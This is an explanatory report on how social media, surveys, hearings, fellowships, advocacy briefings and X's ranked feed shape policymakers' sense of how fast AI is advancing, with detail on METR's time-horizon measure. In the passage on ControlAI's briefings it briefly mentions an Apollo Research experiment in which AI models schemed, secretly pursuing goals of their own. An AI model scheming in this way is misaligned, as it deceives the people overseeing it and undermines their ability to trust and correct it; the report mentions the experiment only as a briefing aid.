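# How social media shapes policymakers' sense of how fast AI is advancing

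## The speed of AI progress and how it can be misjudged

Governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while the technology changes from month to month. The policymakers doing this work are elected legislators, their staff, and executive-branch officials who work on policy. Very few of them test AI systems themselves. They learn what the newest systems can do from other people, now partly through posts, demonstrations and charts that spread on social media. Their sense of how fast AI is advancing therefore depends in part on which of these spread.

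Amplification is the reach a post gains beyond the poster's own followers through reposts, large accounts and a platform's ranking. Many platforms show a ranked feed, in which software orders posts by how likely it predicts each user is to react to them, rather than by time. Influencers also have enough followers to determine which AI news many other people see. A post can spread in these ways without any check on whether it describes the technology fairly.

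A capability is something an AI system can do, as shown by a test or everyday use. Capabilities come in different modalities, or kinds of input and output, such as text, images, video or computer code. Some capabilities are much easier to recognize on a phone screen than others. Anyone can judge a ten-second generated video clip at a glance. An AI agent, which is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself using tools such as a browser or a command line, might spend a night looking for a flaw in a server program. This produces a long text log, and a viewer needs training to see anything remarkable in it.

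### How researchers measure progress

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, the score can no longer rise, and this now happens sooner after a benchmark's release than it used to. Designers respond by picking problems that current systems fail, which makes AI look weak when the benchmark is released and makes the later rise in scores look steep.

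A combined capability index tries to put many benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI system together, so two systems can have comparable scores even if they never took the same test. The units have no natural meaning, though. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure works like a thermometer, on which one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, whether an advance looks large or small depends partly on the measure used.

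METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more intuitive unit in March 2025. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To calculate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

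$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. Each agent has its own fitted values of *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

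For o3, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that OpenAI released in April 2025, *h* was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. Assuming an 80% horizon of one-fifth of *h*, or 22 minutes, gives *β* ≈ 0.86 with natural logarithms. The right-hand column below uses these values of *h* and *β* to apply the formula to tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe. Its figures illustrate the curve and are not o3's measured scores.

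| Task | Human time | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script to convert data, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 64% |
| *The 50% point* | *110 minutes* | *50%* |
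| Speed up a trading-analysis program with custom graphics-chip code | 8 hours | 22% |

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Across all the models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days). The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended.

In METR's latest update, dated November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the headline figures, citing the news site The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The difference between this and a doubling time of 207 days is larger than it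 sounds, because the horizon grows about tenfold in a year instead of about 3.4-fold.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the values for individual models. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human times under various assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

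The time-horizon scale also has a subtler problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Thirteen months later, o3 managed tasks of 110 minutes. Frontier models therefore crossed the 2-to-30-minute range just when the trend first seemed to speed up, so some of that early acceleration may be an artefact of the scale. This doesn't explain the fast growth since then, because difficulty rises fairly evenly outside that range.

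The chart is also one of the most widely shared items in AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes screenshots of it as "posted and reposted to death on X". By February 2026, the whole tech world could seem to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

### What the laboratories report about their own speed

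If AI systems help to build their successors, each advance could speed up the next. AI companies' reports about their own research therefore carry much weight in arguments about the speed of progress, but these reports disagree with one another.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. A month later, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady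 rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building better AI as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

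Part of the conflict arises because Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, while DeepMind's index tracks the results of work. A laboratory can hand over a large share of its research to AI and advance no faster, for instance if every experiment still has to wait for computing power.

METR, an outside evaluator, tried to measure results at Anthropic with unusual access to internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible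 interpretations.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is also different from doubling each researcher's output, and the two are easy to confuse in a short post. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour must speed up for progress to double. Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the guess to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

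"Twice as fast" and "ten times as productive" could both be true of one company in the same month. The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, as Cotra says. Cotra also notes that it matches informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold speed-up, but that is weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, found that a staff survey on the same subject was not very informative because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

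Controlled experiments give firmer numbers on narrower questions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models, but the study was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

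### Three kinds of error

Experts disagree too widely for a policymaker to simply look up the true speed of AI progress, but we can still describe what misjudging it would look like.

One mistake is to overestimate the speed of progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their models complete in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a competent newcomer takes. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Whatever the cause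 of the gap, a legislator who takes "a week of human work" to mean a week of an experienced employee's work will overestimate what the models can do.

Even well-informed people can underestimate the speed of AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The horizon estimated in November, a work week, is about 40 hours, though it was measured on a changed set of tasks. People can also underestimate progress because they get used to it. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* points out that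 feats which would have startled people a year earlier now appear as footnotes in product updates, which makes it hard to keep a calibrated sense of the rate of change.

People can also misjudge AI progress by inferring one capability from another. AI's abilities are uneven, and METR expects that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks would differ by several orders of magnitude. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI agents fail at some spatial puzzles that people find simple, yet quickly finish other jobs that would take a person an extremely long time. In METR's November update, models that could complete very long programming tasks also had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).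 Even on that task, the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Anyone who judged the models' research ability by their coding would have overestimated it, and the reverse inference would have greatly underestimated their coding. Similarly, a convincing deepfake, meaning a generated or altered image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, is good evidence of AI's ability to generate media but poor evidence of its ability to hack.

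One likely source of such errors is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced it in *Availability: A Heuristic for Judging Frequency and Probability* (1973). They asked 152 people about five consonants, including K and R, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. For most of the letters, 105 of them thought the first position was more common, presumably because it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place. In another experiment, 99 people heard a list of 39 names in which the names of one sex were slightly fewer but more famous, and 80 of them wrongly said that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous.

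## Where legislators and their staff learn about AI

Four surveys describe what policymakers in Washington read and watch, and every sponsor has an interest in the results. Penta Group polls federal officials and uses the data to help clients understand how Congress will view their priority issues, according to its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026). Avoq (2026), a communications and lobbying firm, offers custom briefings on its yearly report about the media habits of "policy insiders". The Center Square reported that We Ask DC is a joint project of DCI, a public affairs firm, and Victory Phones, which sells polling. The oldest survey, *Surround Sound* (2019), comes from the Public Affairs Council, a professional association for people who deal with government on behalf of companies and other groups. These sponsors have little reason to falsify results, but they gain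 when clients believe that the right message in the right medium will reach a lawmaker.

| Survey | When | Respondents | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penta Group | February 3 to April 20, 2026 | 2,060 | Federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and agencies, plus "key opinion formers" |
| Avoq | 2026 | No figure in the announcement | A standing panel of Washington "policy insiders" |
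| We Ask DC | 2026 | 400 | People from a list of over 20,000 policymakers, political professionals, policy advocates and issue experts |
| Public Affairs Council | March 1 to 20, 2019 | 173 | 87 congressional staff and 86 federal employees |

An "insider", then, may be someone who tries to influence policy rather than make it. Of the 1,115 Washington insiders in National Journal's *WIA 2016 Executive Summary* (2016), only 122, or 11%, worked on Capitol Hill, and a third worked in the federal executive branch.

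Penta's sample comes closest to the people who make policy. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% of Penta's respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The increase put AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten respondents used AI at least once a day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. In their daily work, 13% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans didn't use it at all.

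Avoq found that 96% of the insiders it surveyed used AI tools, personally or professionally. It also found that they get their news from different sources depending on their politics. Democrats rely heavily on news sites and Republicans on newsletters, while the insiders Avoq classes as MAGA, after Donald Trump's movement, favour X and search. When asked which opinion leaders they follow, Democrats most often named the columnist Ezra Klein, Republicans the congressional reporter Jake Sherman, and MAGA insiders Elon Musk, who owns X.

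In Avoq's 2024 survey of 200 Washington insiders, half from each party, 38% used X several times a day, down from 55% a year earlier, according to PR Daily's *By the Numbers*. Since Musk bought the platform, 82% of the Democrats had cut their use, compared with 19% of the Republicans. LinkedIn kept its audience in both parties. Much of the argument about new AI models happens on X, where people often repost METR's time-horizon chart, so such posts now probably reach Republican offices more directly than Democratic ones.

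In the We Ask DC survey, 53% said social media had overtaken traditional media in shaping politics and policy, while 18% said traditional media still had more influence. Three-quarters used social media regularly, but only 9% trusted it most. DCI's managing partner summarized this as "nobody trusts it", which overstates the result, because someone who trusts newspapers most may still believe much of what they read on LinkedIn. The 53% figure measures insiders' opinions about what influences politics in general, and those who think social media sways other people may still get their own facts elsewhere.

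The Public Affairs Council's poll is small and predates ChatGPT by more than three years, but it reports congressional staff separately from everyone else. Of the 87 congressional staff, 68% spent at least half an hour a day on Twitter, as X was then called, though with so few respondents, chance could shift that figure by about ten points either way. Asked what influences a member's position on legislation, 83% of the staff named constituents' visits in Washington and 57% named constituents' social media posts, the lowest of 13 kinds of communication. About nine in ten respondents trusted Congress's own research and audit agencies.

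None of the four surveys reports where policymakers learn what AI systems can do. Penta asked whether AI informs their views, and which areas most need more federal regulation (51% put AI in their top three). Surveys about AI itself have the same gap. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked more than 100 national security practitioners about AI's risks, timelines and military uses, but not how they had formed their beliefs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, provided funding. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a 2026 poll of congressional aides in which 57% favoured a mix of federal and state AI rules. To learn where policymakers get their beliefs about capabilities, we have to rely on journalists' interviews and accounts by people who train or brief policymakers.

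### Lawmakers' own use of AI

The most direct way to learn what AI can do is to use it, but many senior politicians have little or no experience with it. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) reported for Axios that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. They included Roger Wicker and James Risch, who chair the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The article doesn't include the number of politicians the reporters asked, so we can't use it to estimate what share of Congress avoids AI.

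Several of these politicians had encountered AI only as a feature of other products. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse mentioned Google's AI summaries. Senator Tim Kaine knew a tool that summarizes email chains and often gets them wrong. Senator Jeff Merkley, in a separate interview for NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, recalled exchanging perhaps three sentences with what may have been Amazon's Alexa, "back when it was first starting". Alexa came out in 2014. Someone who judges frontier models by an email summarizer or a decade-old voice assistant will badly underestimate them.

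Critics told Axios that politicians can't grasp how rapidly AI is changing if they never use it. Pallone replied through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know it needs regulating. Kaine said reading widely about AI was enough to legislate on it. The heroin comparison is a sound argument that legislators can regulate AI without using it, since they also write rules for aircraft and reactors they can't operate. It is less helpful for judging how fast AI is changing, because heroin stays the same from year to year and a legislator can learn about it once. Someone who reads about AI needs to keep reading, and depends on whoever selects the reading.

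Other members use AI constantly. "I use it for everything!" Senator John Hickenlooper told Axios, astonished that any senator didn't. Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. In April 2026, over a dozen Democratic senators told NOTUS how they used chatbots, most commonly Claude. Angus King used it on his phone during a hearing to look up wind and solar capacity before questioning the energy secretary. Brian Schatz used it to analyse funding requests from nonprofits.

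What legislators and their staff learn from using AI depends on the tasks they give it. A senator who uses a chatbot as a thesaurus, as Chris Murphy sometimes does, will notice little difference between this year's model and last year's. Mark Kelly tried to build his own applications with Claude, which draws much more directly on the programming ability that has improved so fast. Kelly started because Republicans were using AI in politics and he wanted to understand the capability. The Republican examples in the NOTUS article are campaign advertisements with generated likenesses of opponents.

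Official software gives staff a similarly partial view. According to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are now in use. Both chambers also allow ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House allows Claude. But in spring 2026, POPVOX Foundation's *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff, noted that no parliamentary institution had formally approved AI agents for internal use. Staff who used only the approved tools could become skilled with chatbots without ever seeing an AI system carry out a long task alone.

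Legislators and their staff can also learn about AI from chatbots. One exercise in the POPVOX newsletter has staff ask a chatbot what "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) stands for and what they should know about it. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a video of a conversation with Claude about data privacy, data centres and AI's effect on politics. Senator Tommy Tuberville, who talks to ChatGPT about health programmes on long drives, told the Post that it was like talking to an expert, though not always a correct one. Unless it searches the web, a chatbot has no information about AI progress after its training data ends, including the newest models.

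### Hearings and company experts

Legislators question experts in public hearings, and the experts have often come from the industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed how participants in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024 created narratives about the past, present and future effects of AI, and found that these participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave asked for minimal regulation and maximum government support so that the United States would stay ahead of China, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). Two years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to regulate the technology.

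Company witnesses know things about frontier models that nobody else does, so excluding them would make hearings worse, but their interests can favour either exaggeration or reassurance. A company that wants public money for a race with China benefits if AI seems to be advancing quickly, and one that faces new safety rules benefits if the dangers seem remote. In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, then chair of the House AI task force, had been talking with IBM and its allies for months. Obernolte said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were really that dangerous. The task force's other chair, Ted Lieu, had said a year earlier that he was "freaked out" by such models, and now wanted to know exactly what harm a law should prevent.

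We can't tell from this how much the lobbying changed anyone's mind. Lieu's question was reasonable, and the dangers were harder to demonstrate in 2024 than they are now. Obernolte's doubts, at least, didn't last. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that in June 2026 he and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft law of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models.

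Companies also meet policymakers in private, without opposing witnesses present. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million combined, though the larger sums cover much besides AI. Britain publishes a record of ministers' meetings. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza (2026) reviewed the entries from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted 8.7 industry voices for every other voice in AI meetings at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. The count comes from supporters of an advocacy group that competes with these companies for attention, but anyone can check it against the public records.

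From 1972 until its abolition in the 1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress its own source of technical advice, producing some 750 reports under a board of legislators balanced between the parties. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since built a technology team of more than 100 people, which Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) described to Transformer as "better than nothing". Germany kept its equivalent office and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as the latest figures suggest, they more than triple in six, so even a study that quick for a parliament would describe models noticeably weaker than those available when members read it.

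### Fellows and staff training

Fellowships place people with technical training in congressional offices, usually for about a year. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA, joined Senator Kelly's office in 2023 through a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows assembled by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Wagstaff interviewed on August 15 and flew to Washington on August 30. Wagstaff (2026) writes in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* that the job included analysing proposed laws, developing new ones, meeting companies and agencies, and teaching colleagues to use AI.

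A fellow like this can tell the senator whether a benchmark result means anything, but most offices have nobody who can do that. Wagstaff counts 36 of the association's congressional fellows for about 90 openings, and they come from every branch of science. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress also place technologists in Congress, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains conservative staff. The foundation also helps to run a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics told Transformer that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do good on the whole, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise that it could hire.

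Everyone else can get training, which often starts with the basics. Many staffers have still never logged on to ChatGPT, a POPVOX trainer says in AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, and the trainer attributes this to full calendars rather than reluctance. The sessions therefore cover what a language model is and how to ask it a good question, and the trainer runs the approved models live so that staff can compare the models' answers.

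POPVOX's newsletter shows that staff can learn about AI capabilities that aren't visible on a phone screen, even when those capabilities don't go viral. Its spring 2026 issue, an eight-minute read, explains the difference between chatbots and agents, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers. It adds that Congress, a frequent target of hackers, apparently did not get early access to the model. The issue's practical security advice, however, is about cloned voices on the telephone, a threat that staffers can picture and quickly address by agreeing on a code word.

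Some members have demonstrated AI themselves. Representative Jake Auchincloss read an AI-written speech on the House floor in 2023. Jennifer Wexton, who had lost her voice to a neurological disease, gave a speech with a cloned voice in 2024, and Raja Krishnamoorthi has used a deepfake of himself to raise awareness of deepfakes. Speeches, voices and faces are easier to present in a legislative chamber than an agent's text log.

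### Private briefings by advocacy groups

Advocates who worry about AI's dangers have met with legislators and their staff to make their case. One advocate, who uses the pen name Orpheus, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in Washington in May and June 2023 (Orpheus and hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*). The largest effort on record is by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. By its own count, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States by March 2026 (ControlAI, 2026).

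*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) gives the fullest account. Leticia García Martínez, who has led many of ControlAI's briefings in Britain, estimates that 80–85% of the first 70 or so parliamentarians briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots for basic tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so their offices rarely have anyone with time to study AI. The parliamentarians often heard from technology firms about AI's benefits and welcomed a meeting where they could ask "silly questions".

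American accounts are similar. García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), quotes another advocate, who in February 2025 met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works. Two months later, a district office director asked the same advocate for material to help explain what a data centre is. Briefers have a motive to remember such moments, because ignorance in Congress supports the case for more briefings. Still, the POPVOX trainer, who has no policy to promote, describes the same lack of basic knowledge.

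García Martínez's methods suggest what persuades busy legislators. One is to show them a list of famous signatories to a warning about extinction from AI. Press articles also work, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them. Another aid is a video of under two minutes by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, about an experiment in which models schemed, or secretly pursued goals of their own. The models did this in text, and the video made it easy to watch. García Martínez often jokes that a single robot doing a backflip gives people more gut-level understanding of the coming change than any polished pitch. This is an impression from meetings, not a measurement, though García Martínez's job involves noticing what persuades legislators.

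ControlAI does measure one outcome, which is whether parliamentarians agree to sign a statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By May 2025, one in three of those it had briefed had signed. A year later the rate was 48.5% and the number of signatories had reached 125, according to lgonza, who discloses a conflict of interest as a member of a community that collaborates with ControlAI.

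These figures are impressive as campaigning, but they are weak evidence of what the briefings taught. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, and nobody compared them with similar colleagues who had no briefing. ControlAI also didn't ask them, before and after the briefings, how fast they thought AI was advancing. A legislator could sign out of respect for the Nobel laureates on the list without changing their view of AI's speed.

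The totals also suggest that much of the persuasion happened outside the briefings. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. If each involved one politician who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% gives about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 came by other means, such as email. This fits García Martínez's account that after 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. García Martínez also credits two developments outside the campaign. Sexualized deepfakes had made AI's harms hard to ignore, and the technology was becoming visible in daily life. García Martínez recalls the surprise of first seeing a self-driving car on the street at home.

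### How a viral post reaches a member

No one appears to have traced how a post about AI reaches a legislator, but evidence on the separate channels suggests that it usually goes through staff first. Staff are often younger than the member and spend more time on ranked social media feeds. Representative Cleo Fields doesn't use AI, for example, while the office's 22-year-old press secretary saves three or four hours a week with it. In an office like that, the member may know only what an aide chose to mention about a new model. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that people on the Hill increasingly come with the same vague request: "my boss wants to do something on AI".

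Newsletters and the press carry social media posts to people who never saw them. About 65% of the insiders in Avoq's 2024 survey read newsletters daily, and 59% said that national journalists had at least some influence on policy decisions. A reporter who covers a viral chart may add the caveats that the original left out, or may report only that everyone is talking about it. Either way, the story gains the authority of a publication the office already trusts. Television probably does the same for members who follow little online. It also gives them a reason to form an opinion quickly, since they may have to answer questions about the story on air. The surveys include no figures on television's role in AI news.

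Advocacy groups also reach legislators through constituents. ControlAI worked with online video creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total, and gave the public a tool for writing to legislators. Over 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used it to send more than 160,000 messages. British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these directly won only 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez still believes the messages made MPs more aware of the problem and easier to recruit. This fits the 2019 poll, in which congressional staff rated constituents' emails well above their social media posts.

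Nearly two-thirds of the congressional staff in the 2019 poll said their member personally used Twitter or Facebook. In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including the words "Claude responded", into the public summary of an amendment to the defence bill. A screenshot spread on social media, and Luna replied, "Not a shocker. Most staff use it."

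## How ranked feeds and large accounts select AI news

Ranked feeds and large accounts both select the AI news that people see on social media. X's feed is the easiest to examine, because the company publishes much of the feed's code and several research teams have compared the feed with a plain list of recent posts.

### How a ranked feed chooses posts

In notes to the code it released in May, X (2026) describes how its "For You" feed selects posts. When someone opens the feed, the software first gathers candidates, including recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, one model turns the user's past likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a similar list, and the software picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. It then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked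 accounts.

Next, a neural network based on Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI, estimates how likely this user is to react to each candidate in each of 15 ways. Eleven of these are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing or pausing over the post. The other four are marking it "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. The post's score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

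where *P* is the estimated chance of a reaction and *w* is its weight, which is negative for the four signs of annoyance. The software lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts those of posts by strangers, sorts everything by score and shows the top of the list. A last filter removes spam and gore. None of the 15 reactions measures whether a post is accurate or important.

Suppose an aide who mostly reads about politics opens the feed, and the posts it could show include a striking ten-second AI-generated video and a technical report on an AI agent that found flaws in server software. The numbers in this table, including the weights, are invented.

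| Reaction | Invented weight | Video: chance | Video: points | Report: chance | Report: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 0.08 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Share | 20 | 1.5% | 0.30 | 0.6% | 0.12 |
| Watch or read for ten seconds | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.05 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.4% | −0.20 | 0.2% | −0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **0.48** | | **0.12** |

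The feed ranks the video first, with four times the report's score, although the aide is twice as likely to reject it. For a security specialist, it might rank the report first. If the specialist had a 10% chance of liking the report, 2% of replying, 3% of sharing it, 50% of reading it for ten seconds and 0.1% of marking it "not interested", the report would score 1.10. A feed like this shows hacking results mainly to people who already read about hacking.

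In October 2026 Musk outlined changes meant to better predict how long users look at a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The effect on feeds is unclear. The changes might help long technical posts, but only with users who are likely to read them. If the invented weight for ten seconds of attention rose from 0.5 to 5, the aide's scores would become 2.28 for the video and 0.57 for the report, so the video would still score four times as high.

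The real weights became public on August 13, 2026. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026) is a Russian news report on the release. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who reads each release with Claude's help, gives later figures of 0.708 points for a like, 20 for copying a link, −55.72 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. These later figures are one user's reading of the code. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because the software multiplies it by the chance of the reaction, and few people report a post or copy its link.

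If the figures are right, one expected rejection cancels almost 79 expected likes, so the "not interested" penalty can keep technical news from spreading beyond specialists. The feed also drops posts after 48 hours. If someone spends a week checking a claim about a new model, the original post will be gone from the feed when they finish, and they will have to attract attention with a new one.

Published weights go out of date quickly. Mick lists five values for the "not interested" penalty between August and late 2026, starting at −43.2. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms adjust their weights often and that Twitter had already done so once since the release. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that publishing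 part of the code makes the ranking clearer, partly because Grok's role in it was not explained. The weights are of little use without the network's predictions, and in May X released only a miniature version of that network. Researchers have to look at what the feed shows real users to learn what it promotes.

### Experiments on X's feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the ranked feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Several hundred of them also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, so the researchers could compare what the same person would have seen under both settings.

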